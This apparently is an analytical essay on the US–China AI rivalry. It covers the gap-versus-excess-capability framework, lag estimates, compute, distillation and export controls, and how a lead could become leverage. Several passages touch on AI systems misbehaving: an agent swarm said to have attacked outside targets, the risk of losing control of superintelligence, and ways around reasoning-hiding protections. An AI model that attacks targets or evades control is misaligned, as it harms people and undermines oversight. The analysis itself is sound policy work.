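# The US–China gap in AI capability compared with the danger of capability itself

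## The two dangers being compared

Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) brings two dangers that bear on the rivalry between the United States and China. The first comes from a gap in capability between them. If either country gets far enough ahead, it might be able to coerce the other, or it might frighten the other into attacking before the gap grows. The second comes from the level of capability itself. The frontier, meaning the most capable systems at a given time, might advance faster than anyone's ability to make it safe, whichever country built it. Governments have to weigh the two dangers together because a measure against one can worsen the other. For example, slowing American AI companies gives safety research more time but also gives Chinese companies a chance to catch up.

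The two concerns came into open conflict in September 2026. On 8 September, Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, told a Washington audience that if China were "to pull away from us on AI, then nothing else would matter", according to The Straits Times' *US’ Bessent warns ‘nothing would matter’ if China wins the AI race*. He added that the US could not pause because China would not, according to NDTV Profit's *'Iron Dome Wouldn't Matter If China Wins AI'*.

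The following weekend Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, asked his own industry to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, and he pointed to a swarm of OpenAI's software agents that had attacked outside targets that summer. By "pacing" he meant slowing the growth of capability, without halting it, so that safety work can keep up. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon voiced support, as did more than 1,300 computer scientists in an open letter on the tools that pacing would need.

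House Speaker Mike Johnson replied within days that the US could not have a moratorium without losing its edge over China. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reported his remark alongside the view of Chinese experts that both American camps shared the goal of containing China.

### How developers build AI, and how others follow them

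Developers train an AI model by running a program that adjusts its parameters, which are billions of numbers, until the model predicts large amounts of data well and does well on set tasks. Training a model and running it for customers both take a great deal of computing power, or compute, most of which comes from specialised chips. Anthropic's policy paper on competition with China, *2028* (2026), calls access to these chips the most important ingredient in developing AI. American and allied companies lead in designing and making the chips, and the US government uses export controls to restrict China's supply of the most advanced ones and of the machines that make them.

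A follower has other ways to catch up. One is distillation, in which it trains its own model on the outputs of a better one and so cheaply copies part of that model's ability. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* uses the broader term "drafting", from cycling, where a rider close behind another meets less wind. Drafting includes distillation, published ideas, training data that gets cheaper after a few months, and outright theft.

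Anyone can download, run and modify the trained parameters of an open-weight model. Most of China's leading developers release their best models as open-weight, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, though Anthropic thinks they have begun to withhold the best ones. Open-weight models matter for both dangers because they give capability to whoever is behind and users can remove the developer's safeguards.

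### The main positions

The Trump administration gives priority to keeping the US lead over China. Its AI Action Plan is titled "Winning the Race", and Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, has said that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", alignment being the work of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) quotes him as an example of the thinking it opposes.

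Amodei wants to slow down and keep the lead over China. In May 2026, four months before his essay, Anthropic had asked for tighter export controls and action against distillation, which it thought might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. In a passage quoted in Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Amodei writes that companies in democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead, because beyond that point Chinese projects that have not slowed will pull ahead. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still called stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". The same essay announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next flagship model by at least six weeks, as La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reported. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, is less worried about the effects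 of slowing down, arguing that the real American advantage is having about nine times China's compute, not a few months of research.

Anthropic has money at stake in this debate. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that the company was winning the commercial race when its chief executive proposed to slow it, and that it was preparing to sell shares to the public. Slowing every company tends to benefit the leader. Tighter rules on chips and distillation would also hamper Chinese competitors whose open-weight models cost customers far less. These interests don't refute the argument, and a six-week delay presumably costs Anthropic something, but they are a reason to check the company's claims about China against other sources. The same caution applies to the opposite camp, since technology lobbyists have cited the race with China when asking Congress to block state regulation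 of AI.

A third group would restrain capability first. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) list three ways a race could go wrong: the rival might win, the race might start a war, or humanity might lose control of superintelligence, meaning AI systems far more capable than people at nearly all mental work. Losing control could endanger human survival, so they want the US to put safety first, both alone and jointly with others, and to avoid provoking a race that China does not yet seem determined to run. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz takes a similar view in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, where he calls even the safety standard that Anthropic holds up for its competitors "woefully inadequate".

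Arbel and Tokson, both law professors, argue that AI competition is not a race because it has no finish line, short of one country permanently disabling the other. They add that knowledge leaks, so when the leader speeds up, the follower often does too. They value an American lead in AI as they would a lead in any other industry, and think regulators should weigh it against its drawbacks, as they would for drugs or cars. Their advice overlaps heavily with that of Rendall and colleagues, who fear a race partly because the prize might be real and a state that believed in it might do something desperate, whereas Arbel and Tokson mostly doubt that the prize would last. They do accept that superintelligence could bring enormous strategic advantages, and they call it reckless to build one before anyone knows how to align it.

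### The gap and the excess

Much of this disagreement gets clearer once the two dangers have separate measures. Fudenberg and Koh, economists at MIT and Columbia, supply a pair. They model two competing firms, though they think that their results might also apply to the US and China. Write $A_L$ for the capability of the leader, $A_F$ for that of the follower, and $X$ for the safe level, meaning the highest capability that developers and institutions know how to make safe. Then

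$$G = A_L - A_F \qquad \text{and} \qquad D = A_L - X.$$

$G$ is the capability gap, or lead. $D$ is excess capability, the distance of the frontier above the safe level. $G$ does not depend on the safe level, and $D$ is the same whichever country leads. People state the gap in months, test scores or compute, but $D$ has no agreed scale because nobody can yet say exactly where the safe level lies.

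In the model, the risk of disaster at any moment depends only on $D$. The risk is zero while the frontier is at or below the safe level. Above that level, it never falls as $D$ grows, and it may jump as soon as the frontier crosses the line. The risk persists through a pause, because systems that are already too capable stay that way until safety work catches up. The gap affects only profits, with each firm earning more as its own capability rises and less as its rival's does. The model is useful for its definitions and for showing how the two quantities move, but it cannot show which danger is greater because it omits coercion and war, which make up most of the danger from the gap.

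"Excess capability" could also mean how capable frontier systems are, without comparison to a safe level. This reading has some merit, since Amodei argues that a swarm of agents no worse behaved than OpenAI's, but more capable, could have done catastrophic damage, so capability does determine how bad a failure can get. Distance from the safe level, $D$, is still the more useful measure, because a very capable system that its developers understand and can correct may be less dangerous than a weaker one that they don't understand and can't correct. If capability alone were the measure, a government could only respond by stopping development, whereas $D$ falls if the safe level rises.

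Fudenberg and Koh make the questionable simplification that the safe level rises at a fixed rate, whatever the firms do. Amodei thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have made little sense because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones, while they can learn a lot from current models. If he is right, the safe level depends partly on the frontier, and a slowdown improves safety more at some times than at others.

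It also matters which country leads, at least to the people affected. An American lead of 10 and a Chinese lead of 10 give the same $G$, but they worry very different people. Washington fears a Chinese lead. Victor Gao of the Centre for China and Globalisation said in a speech reported by NDTV Profit that China would never allow any country to achieve AI dominance.

### A worked example

Suppose the US stands at 100 on an invented scale of capability, China at 90 and the safe level at 95. The frontier is then 5 above the safe level, and the American lead is 10. The table shows this starting point and three ways the next period might go. In each, safety work raises the safe level by 2.

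| What happens | US | China | Safe level | Excess *D* | Gap *G* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 90 | 95 | 5 | 10 |
| Both countries gain 10 | 110 | 100 | 97 | 13 | 10 |
| The US waits, China gains 10 | 100 | 100 | 97 | 3 | 0 |
| The US waits, China stays at 90 | 100 | 90 | 97 | 3 | 10 |

When both countries gain 10, the lead stays the same but the excess more than doubles, a change that the gap alone doesn't show. When the US waits and China keeps going, the excess shrinks a little and the lead disappears. In the last row, the excess shrinks and the lead remains, which is the outcome advocates of pacing with a lead want.

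The last two rows differ more if the wait is longer. At 2 per period, the safe level takes two and a half periods to rise from 95 to 100. If China stays at 90 throughout, the excess is then zero and the US still leads by 10. If China instead gains 10 per period, it reaches 115, the excess is 15, three times what it was at the start, and China leads. A country that waits alone reduces the excess only until its rival catches up and starts to raise the frontier, which is why Amodei ties the length of any slowdown to the size of the lead.

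There are also two ways to widen the US lead, speeding up the US or slowing China, and they affect the excess differently. In the row where both countries gain 10, raising the US gain to 15 would bring the lead to 15 and the excess to 18. Holding China's gain to 5 instead would also bring the lead to 15, but the excess would be 13. Export controls aim to slow China, and removing safety rules from American companies aims to speed them up.

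The two rows in which the US waits are extremes because they treat China's speed as independent of America's. The ChinaTalk article disputes this, arguing that if US companies release fewer new models, Chinese companies have less to follow. It concludes that an American slowdown would probably shrink the US lead but not eliminate it, so the likely outcome is somewhere between the two rows.

### Three questions that people run together

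The "greater" danger may mean the one that is worse in total, counting both how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says* (Seth, 2026) gives Bessent's answer in its headline. Rendall and colleagues lean the other way, because humanity might recover from a lost contest between states but might not from losing control of superintelligence.

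A government deciding what to do next also needs to know which danger is growing faster. When David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said of the American lead that "every month counts", he was talking about the value of one more month. His claim could be true even if the total danger from a Chinese lead were modest. In the example, when both countries gain 10, all of the growth is in the excess. An official who thought a Chinese lead the worse catastrophe could still decide from that row to spend the next billion dollars on safety research. It is also uncertain how much risk each further unit of excess adds. Fudenberg and Koh assume that the risk climbs less steeply the further the frontier is above the safe level, so the first units of excess add the most risk in their model. Nobody has measured whether real systems behave like that.

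A separate question is which danger policy can reduce. Bessent's remark that China won't pause is relevant here, although he offered it to support his ranking. If he is right, that limits what an American slowdown can achieve, but it doesn't change how bad a loss of control would be. In the example, export controls hold down China's 90, safety research raises the 95, and pacing holds the US at 100 for a while. An agreement between the two governments could restrain both countries at once, if each could check that the other was complying.

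## How far ahead the United States is

Most published estimates for 2026 put China between four and nine months behind the US in AI capability. They differ because they cover different models and skills, and because a lag in months isn't the same measure as a gap in test scores.

The research organisation Epoch AI combines scores from many tests into the Epoch Capabilities Index, and every model at the top of that index since 2023 has been American. The US government tests Chinese models through its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI (2026) evaluated the open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April, and its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) covered a newer open-weight model from a Beijing company in July. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) ran hacking tests on the same two models for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. In October,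 Bloomberg Intelligence compared scores on LiveBench, which ranks models on questions, puzzles and tasks, according to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026). ChinaTalk reviewed several such estimates in December and put the US lead at six to seven months.

| Source | What it compared | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese and US models on its index, since 2023 | 7 months on average, between 4 and 14 |
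| Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models on its index, since January 2026 | 4 months, or 8 points |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and US models, nine tests in five fields | 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 and US models | About 6 months overall, 4 on hacking |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 Pro and closed models, hacking only | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 in 2025 |
| The Business Times | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Anthropic's best model on LiveBench | 3% of the score |
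| ChinaTalk | Its own judgement from other estimates | 6 to 7 months, or 13 to 14 without drafting |

Closed models are those whose developers keep the parameters private. The row comparing them with open-weight models doesn't strictly compare the two countries, because it leaves out China's closed models and would include an American open-weight model.

### Why the estimates differ

The measured gap depends heavily on the choice of tests. By DeepSeek's own data, V4 Pro was about as good as American models that were two months old. CAISI put it level with GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. In mathematics, V4 Pro trailed OpenAI's newer GPT-5.5 by at most three points. On PortBench, a private CAISI test of rewriting programs in another programming language, it scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Developers can tune a model to public tests, and public questions can leak into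 its training data. Private tests are therefore better evidence of general ability, although outsiders can't check them.

CAISI combines the results with a method from exam statistics. It gives each model $i$ an ability $\theta_i$ and each task $j$ a difficulty $\delta_j$, and fits both so that the probability of success is

$$p_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - \delta_j)}}.$$

On CAISI's scale, a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds on any given task were about 14 times as high. The method assumes that one number can represent a model's ability in all five fields. That assumption fits DeepSeek V4 Pro poorly, because it nearly matches GPT-5.5 in mathematics but is far behind in hacking.

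CAISI's charts also show the American lead widening, whereas an index from the company Artificial Analysis shows it roughly constant. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* points out this difference and suggests that CAISI may have a political agenda. That suspicion is reasonable, but CAISI committed to its tests before it saw the results. UK AISI's results on hacking were also similar, with both institutes finding GLM-5.2 about level with Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier.

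Even within hacking, the gap depends on the type of task. UK AISI's four-month figure for GLM-5.2 comes from 70 short tasks, each testing a particular skill, with five attempts allowed at each. The figure of almost seven months comes from simulated networks, in which the model has to carry out a long attack by itself. One of these attacks takes 32 steps, and UK AISI thinks it would take a human expert about 20 hours. The simulated networks have no active defenders, and UK AISI treats them as weaker evidence because it has only a few. It also thinks its setup slightly understates what the open-weight models can do.

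A lag in months can also hide how much the leader has just improved. Suppose a follower draws level with the leader, and the leader releases a much better model the next day. The follower is then only one day behind, because its level was the best in the world a day earlier, but it might need a year to match the new model. Epoch AI finds that open-weight models are four months and 8 points behind, and that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, 8 points take about seven months, and something like this may explain why the lag is only four.

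Hacking ability jumped in this way in April 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest gains that UK AISI had recorded. UK AISI warned that its estimate of four to seven months did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat those gains. Three months later the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which became the first Chinese model to top the coding ranking of the website Arena, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026) counted that it beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 tests that Moonshot published. But *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that it never achieved the most serious kind of break-in on 41 software flaws, while the best American models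 managed it on about 20. In the 32-step attack, it reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. Kimi K3 did finish the whole attack in one of ten attempts, so it is far from harmless, but it was further behind in hacking than its place in the coding ranking suggested.

Percentages of a score are the hardest figures to interpret. Bloomberg Intelligence's 3% gap comes from LiveBench, where DeepSeek's model scored 81.1 points and Anthropic's scored 83.4, but DeepSeek's model lost 14% more points than Anthropic's. As models approach the top of a test, the differences between their scores have to shrink, whatever happens on harder tasks. Stanford's figure of a 2.7% gap on one ranking needs similar caution, because a percentage depends on how the scale is constructed and where its zero is. On the Artificial Analysis index, where the top models are further from the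 maximum score, the best Chinese model had 47 points and the best American one 65 in late November, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*. That is a gap of 28%, seven weeks after Bloomberg Intelligence's figure. Newer American models account for some of the difference between the two figures, but surely not most of it.

None of these tests covers models that companies keep for their own use. ChinaTalk argues that the tests therefore understate the American lead, because Anthropic and OpenAI often hold their best models internally for months while Chinese companies tend to rush theirs out. It would add two months to correct for this, raising Epoch's average from seven months to nine, although the article's headline figure remains six to seven. The correction would be smaller if Chinese companies have begun to withhold their best models too.

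### What a lag in months amounts to

One common measure of AI capability is the length of task a system can complete, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. If that length doubles every $T$ months, a leader that is $L$ months ahead can complete tasks $2^{L/T}$ times as long as the follower can.

| Lag | Length doubles every 7 months | Length doubles every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.8 times | 2.8 times |
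| 8 months | 2.2 times | 4 times |
| 12 months | 3.3 times | 8 times |
| 24 months | 11 times | 64 times |

A six-month lead is therefore a larger gap in capability when progress is faster. Progress seems to have sped up. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two, and that the task lengths measured by the research group METR began growing 40% faster in October 2024. A 40% acceleration would cut a doubling time of seven months to five, and a six-month lead would then be a factor of 2.3 in task length.

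A lead can shrink in months while the ratio of task lengths grows. The middle of UK AISI's range fell from 8 months in 2025 to 5.5 in 2026. If the doubling time for task length had fallen from seven months to four over the same period, the ratio would have risen from 2.2 to 2.6. Whether such a ratio matters depends on what the longer tasks are. The leading country's system might be a somewhat more useful programmer, or it might be able to run an attack from start to finish when the other country's system cannot.

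### What the lead rests on

The largest American advantage is in compute, though estimates of it vary considerably. Parrack uses a ratio of nine to one for the two countries, and about 3.5 to 1 for a leading US company and a Chinese counterpart. He estimates that the second ratio makes the US company's research about 1.9 times as fast when the two companies' models are equally good. This speedup is smaller than the compute ratio, roughly its square root, because researchers can't split every project into parts that run at the same time.

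The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, estimates that the leading US companies have about 16 times as much compute as the leading Chinese companies, even counting what the Chinese companies rent abroad. Based on how capability has grown with compute in the past, IFP estimates that this advantage alone should produce a lead of about 13 months, ChinaTalk reports. A 16-fold advantage is four doublings, so if each doubling adds the same amount of time, each adds a little over three months, and Parrack's ratio of nine to one would produce a lead of about ten months. Halving China's compute would then add only about three months to the lead, which is a reason not to expect too much from any single export rule.

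Figures for chip production are more lopsided. Anthropic cites a forecast, based on company product plans, of the total processing performance of the chips that Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, and the American company Nvidia will produce. It puts Huawei at 4% of Nvidia in 2026 (a ratio of 25 to 1) and 2% in 2027 (50 to 1). The forecast counts only new chips from these two firms. It leaves out the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves, which would widen the gap, and the American chips that Chinese companies already own or rent, which would narrow it. Those foreign chips are probably why Parrack's ratio is so much lower. Anthropic also cites a study that gives the US about 11 times China's compute if Washington tightens its restrictions. Just Security, a law and policy website, cites a Federal Reserve analysis from October 2025 in which the US held about 74% of the world's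 high-end compute.

Huawei is behind partly because of export controls on chipmaking machines, and partly because Chinese firms can't yet mass-produce the fast memory that AI chips need. These constraints also make its individual chips slower. Nvidia's Rubin does up to 25 times as many low-precision calculations per second as Huawei's forthcoming Ascend 950DT, according to figures in Tom's Hardware.

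Qian argues that China's other strengths do not make up for its shortage of chips. China generates about twice as much electricity as the US, and cheap power helps it run less efficient chips. But she argues that power is of little use without the chips, and that industry uses almost two-thirds of it. She also doubts that Chinese researchers are going home. Of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers who worked at US institutions in 2019, 87 were still at US institutions in 2025. Chinese companies pay roughly an eighth as much and have less compute for experiments. Companies in both countries also start with largely the same data from the internet, only about 1.1% of which is in Chinese. Her case is persuasive for the next year or two, the period that matters for a slowdown, but it is weaker for the longer run because China is spending heavily to fix its chip shortage.

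### What erodes the lead

A post on the forum LessWrong by tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, separates the capability that China produces with its own compute, talent and data from what it gets from the US. ChinaTalk estimates the second part. IFP's compute figures imply a US lead of 13 months, but Chinese models are six or seven months behind, so what China gets from the US may close about half the lead. IFP estimates that distillation alone closes 6.5 months of it. This estimate is based on scarce evidence, such as DeepSeek's published experiments in distilling its own R1 model, and others' estimates vary a lot.

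Distillation is an ordinary technique. Companies use it to make smaller versions of their own models, according to CNAS (2026), another Washington think tank. The dispute is about collecting a competitor's outputs in violation of its terms of service. In testimony to the US Senate, Toner (2026) described Anthropic's report that three Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax) had used more than 24,000 accounts for over 16 million exchanges with Anthropic's models. ChinaTalk attributes about 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax and reports a later campaign by Alibaba with 151 million. Both companies concentrated on software work, where China is closest to the US.

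The accusations come from competitors, and several leading Chinese companies deny that distillation explains their progress. But *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* (Cheung, 2026) describes Chinese academic and industry papers from 2024 to 2026 that explain how to distill models. A count of exchanges doesn't show how much ability passed from one model to another, so the papers support the claim that distillation happens more strongly than the claim that it is worth six months.

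American companies have started to close this route. The reasoning that models write before they answer is especially valuable as training data, and Anthropic and OpenAI now hide the full version. Anthropic says early evidence suggests its measures have cut the amount of data distillers get by 90 to 99%. OpenAI says its own testers' success rate at recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54% to under 1%. ChinaTalk doubts that this will be enough. Resellers in China offer access to American models through foreign proxies, and some sell their customers' questions and answers as training data. Researchers have also trained a model to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, an answer and a short summary. Hiding the reasoning protects less in programming, because customers still see the code and every action the model takes, and can test whether the code works.

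Chinese companies get chips by several routes. US prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China, according to Anthropic. Chinese companies can also rent chips abroad, which is simpler. When Anthropic published its paper in May, US law covered the sale of chips but not their remote use, and Alibaba and ByteDance were reportedly training their best models in South-East Asian data centres full of chips they could not buy. The US Commerce Department has since tightened the rules on such rentals. By late November, Tom's Hardware relayed reports that Zhipu, the developer of the GLM models (also called Z.ai), had delayed releases for lack of chips and that data centres in the region had spare capacity. It suggested that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind as a result. This early evidence rests on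 other outlets' reporting, but it fits the view that rented chips had been limiting the gap.

Washington can also license sales of chips, which would make smuggling less necessary. In Anthropic's pessimistic scenario for 2028, China meets its own demand with licensed, smuggled or rented American chips, which leaves it with older chips to export. Strict controls, on the other hand, could push China to make better chips sooner. DeepSeek is moving its software to Huawei's hardware, and the Bloomberg Intelligence analyst thinks Chinese researchers' skill with domestic chips raises doubts about the controls' usefulness. Anthropic replies that Beijing was investing heavily in chips long before the controls began and still cannot make enough. It quotes an executive at a Chinese cloud company who called the impact of supplying American chips "huge, really huge". The executive's remark is stronger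 evidence than Anthropic's own claim, because Anthropic would gain from tighter controls.

Theft could erase the lead much faster than any of this. A copy of a model's parameters contains everything its developer produced in months of computing. Citing the research organisation RAND, Parrack says the leading American companies are not on course to protect themselves against a state. He calls the lead "functionally illusory" if a rival can take it overnight. A thief would still need compute to run the stolen model for many users and to train the next one.

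Ideas spread without anyone breaking a rule, because researchers gossip, change jobs and read each other's papers. Epoch AI thinks news of a breakthrough alone helps other companies, because they then know it is possible and put effort into copying it. A small team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. Companies that wait can also pay less for training material, because sellers who charge leading companies high prices for new collections of automatically marked practice tasks often offer them more widely and for far less some months later. Ideas also flow from China to the US, particularly ways of using chips more efficiently, though ChinaTalk thinks American innovations far outnumber them.

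### Whether the lead could reach 12 to 24 months

Anthropic's forecast of a 12- to 24-month lead by 2028 depends on the US and its allies closing the gaps in controls on chips, rented compute and chipmaking machines, and stopping most distillation. The forecast also assumes that Chinese chipmakers stay years behind. The paper gives no calculation for the range.

The IFP figures allow a rough check of the forecast. If each doubling of relative compute is worth a little over three months, a 12-month lead needs a ratio of about 13 to 1 with no distillation. That is within the range of current estimates, so the lower end of the forecast is plausible if the defences work. A 24-month lead would need a ratio of roughly 170 to 1. No published estimate is near that, though this calculation stretches IFP's rule well beyond the evidence behind it. Without such a ratio, the lead would have to help the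 US pull further ahead. Anthropic expects this, arguing that companies with more compute discover more efficient methods and that their models increasingly help to build their successors. Other companies could still copy those methods, so the upper end seems to require that the US prevent nearly every leak and that AI greatly speed up AI research.

### Adoption, robotics and manufacturing

All of these figures compare the best models, not how countries use them. Anthropic accepts that China could make up for weaker models by adopting them faster in its economy and security services.

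Lower prices help Chinese models compete. One run of UK AISI's long hacking test cost about $85 with either of two Anthropic models, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. DeepSeek's model was less capable than Anthropic's on that test, but many customers don't need the most capable model. The Decoder notes that the American programming company Cursor built its own model on a Chinese open-weight one. According to Bloomberg Intelligence, Chinese models are also catching up with American ones in user numbers, although price wars could keep the industry unprofitable until 2030. Anthropic maintains that businesses still adopt Chinese open-weight models less than closed ones.

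Compute also limits adoption, because every use of a model takes some. Parrack calculates that if China put half its compute into research and the US matched that amount, the US would have about 17 times as much left as China for running models. The US could then run many more AI workers than China, if American firms and agencies found work for them.

China's best claim to be ahead is in physical production. It is the world's largest manufacturer, and its government gives high priority to "embodied intelligence", meaning AI that controls robots and other machines. A country with more factories has more places to use such systems and more capacity to build them, and tests of coding or mathematics don't measure either advantage. Qian cautions that Americans often mistake Beijing's stated ambitions for achievements, so a national robotics plan is weak evidence that China leads in robotics. But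 China's industrial base already exists, and a few more months' lead in models would do little to help the United States match it.

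## How a lead could become power over a rival

A lead in AI gives a country power over its rival only if it changes what the rival does. Leverage is the ability to cause that change by threatening, withholding or offering something. Many people who want the US to stay ahead assume that better models will bring leverage, but few explain how. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, tried to explain it in *Situational Awareness* (2024), an essay series he published just after founding an investment firm focused on advanced AI. Anthropic's May 2026 paper on competition with China makes a more cautious version of the case.

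### From better models to a rival that gives way

Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to amount to billions of automated scientists, who would do decades of military research in a few years. He uses the 1991 Gulf War to illustrate the advantage this would give. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world and plenty of time to dig in, but a US-led coalition with weapons 20 to 30 years ahead beat it in a ground war of 100 hours. By his figures, the coalition lost 292 dead and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 dead and more than 3,000 tanks.

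Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be decisive, and that a few months might be enough if AI improved itself very quickly. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls such a lead a decisive strategic advantage, meaning one large enough to let its holder dominate every rival. Aschenbrenner proposes that the US offer China a deal once it is clear that the US will win. The US would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence, and China would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of the technology. He expects China to agree because it would know it couldn't win.

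Anthropic describes the competition as a contest with no finish line and doesn't predict domination. In its optimistic scenario for 2028, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, so China has to wait until 2029 or 2030 for abilities that US companies release in 2028. Anthropic expects this lead to deter aggression, attract allies, and give Washington "significant leverage" over Beijing on AI governance, trade and strategic competition. It doesn't explain what Washington would threaten or withhold, or what Beijing would concede.

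Both arguments need the same chain to hold.

| Link | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| Better models make research much faster | AI does most of the work, and slow experiments or scarce compute don't hold it back |
| Faster research produces a usable advantage | The leader builds and fields the results before its rival catches up |
| The advantage makes the rival give way | The rival can't neutralise the advantage, and conceding costs it less than resisting |

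The Gulf War comparison depends on how much research speeds up and how long the lead is. If research runs at $s$ times its normal speed, and the follower is $L$ years behind on the same path, the technology gap is $s \times L$ years of normal progress. Aschenbrenner imagines a century of military progress in under a decade, which makes $s$ a little over 10. At that speed, a lead of two to three years equals 20 to 30 years of normal progress, as in the Gulf War. A one-year lead equals only about ten, and ChinaTalk's estimate of the current American lead, six to seven months, equals five or six. A gap of five or six years would still help in a war, but it is well short of what the coalition had in 1991. If research runs at its normal speed, the same American lead equals only six or seven months of progress.

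So the argument depends almost entirely on the multiplier. If research keeps accelerating, the most recent months matter most, which is why Aschenbrenner thinks a short lead might be enough. But a large increase in one input often produces a much smaller increase in speed. For example, Parrack estimates that 3.5 times the compute makes AI research about 1.9 times as fast. This estimate provides little direct evidence about weapons research, which also requires people to build and test prototypes.

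James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford, questions the second link in his chapter of a RAND volume, *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). If an AI worked out how to make swarms of drones fight extremely well, a country would still have to set up the factories and reorganise its armed forces around the new weapon. Both tasks involve thousands of small decisions by people who disagree and know different things. Fearon therefore suspects that the biggest military gains will go to the country that best uses AI to make its arms industry more efficient, which depends as much on politics and organisation as on models.

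Anthropic claims that a government could field a new ability in weeks. This is believable for software, such as a hacking tool or better target recognition for existing drones, but much less so for anything that needs a new production line. Aschenbrenner's answer is that AI will also solve robotics, so that robots build more robot factories and the leader's economy grows by tens of percent a year. But if factory capacity limits how quickly a lead in models turns into weapons, China's larger industrial base might let it build the hardware first, even if the US had the designs first.

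The Gulf War is also an awkward example for the last link. Despite the coalition's superiority, Saddam Hussein ignored a United Nations deadline to leave Kuwait, and the coalition had to fight to get him out. A country can be strong enough to win a war easily and still fail to get what it wants by threatening one. Unlike Iraq, China also has nuclear weapons.

### Hacking as a worked case

Hacking is a good test of the chain because one company had a clear lead in it for a while and a model can hack without anything being manufactured. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and gave it only to selected partners. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded at 73% of expert-level tasks. No model had completed any task at that level before April 2025. Mythos Preview was also the first model to finish the institute's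 32-step simulated attack on a company network, which it did in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, reports that a newer version of the model finished the company network in six of ten attempts. It also finished a second simulation, which involves the systems that control industrial equipment, in three of ten attempts, where the earlier version had failed completely. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished the company network in three of ten attempts, so Anthropic's lead over its nearest American competitor was already small. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* puts Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend in hacking ability and GPT-5.5 two to three months ahead.

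These simulations are easier than real attacks on important targets. They have no active defenders, start the model inside the network, and don't penalise it for setting off alarms. UK AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself, but that the tests couldn't show whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. Military networks are probably well defended.

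An attacker with plenty of compute can benefit from even a low success rate by trying repeatedly. If each attempt has a 30% chance of success, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in five is $1 - 0.7^5$, or 83%. UK AISI also found that Mythos Preview's performance was still improving at the largest compute budget the institute tried. The American advantage in compute may therefore matter as much as the lead in models. However, a defender who noticed the first failed attempt would be harder to surprise with the next.

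Anthropic uses Mythos Preview to argue that it matters which country builds such a powerful model first. If a Chinese laboratory had done so, it says, the Chinese government would have had first access and could have used the model to get further into critical American infrastructure. The argument is reasonable as far as it goes, since China already has an active hacking force and a government that discovered many unknown flaws would be tempted to keep them secret. But Anthropic's evidence of the model's power is also evidence of how defenders can use it. The developers of the Firefox browser, who had access to Mythos Preview, fixed more security bugs in April than in all of 2025. Each fix removes a way in for every attacker, including the United States. These are Anthropic's claims about its own product, but outsiders can count the fixes.

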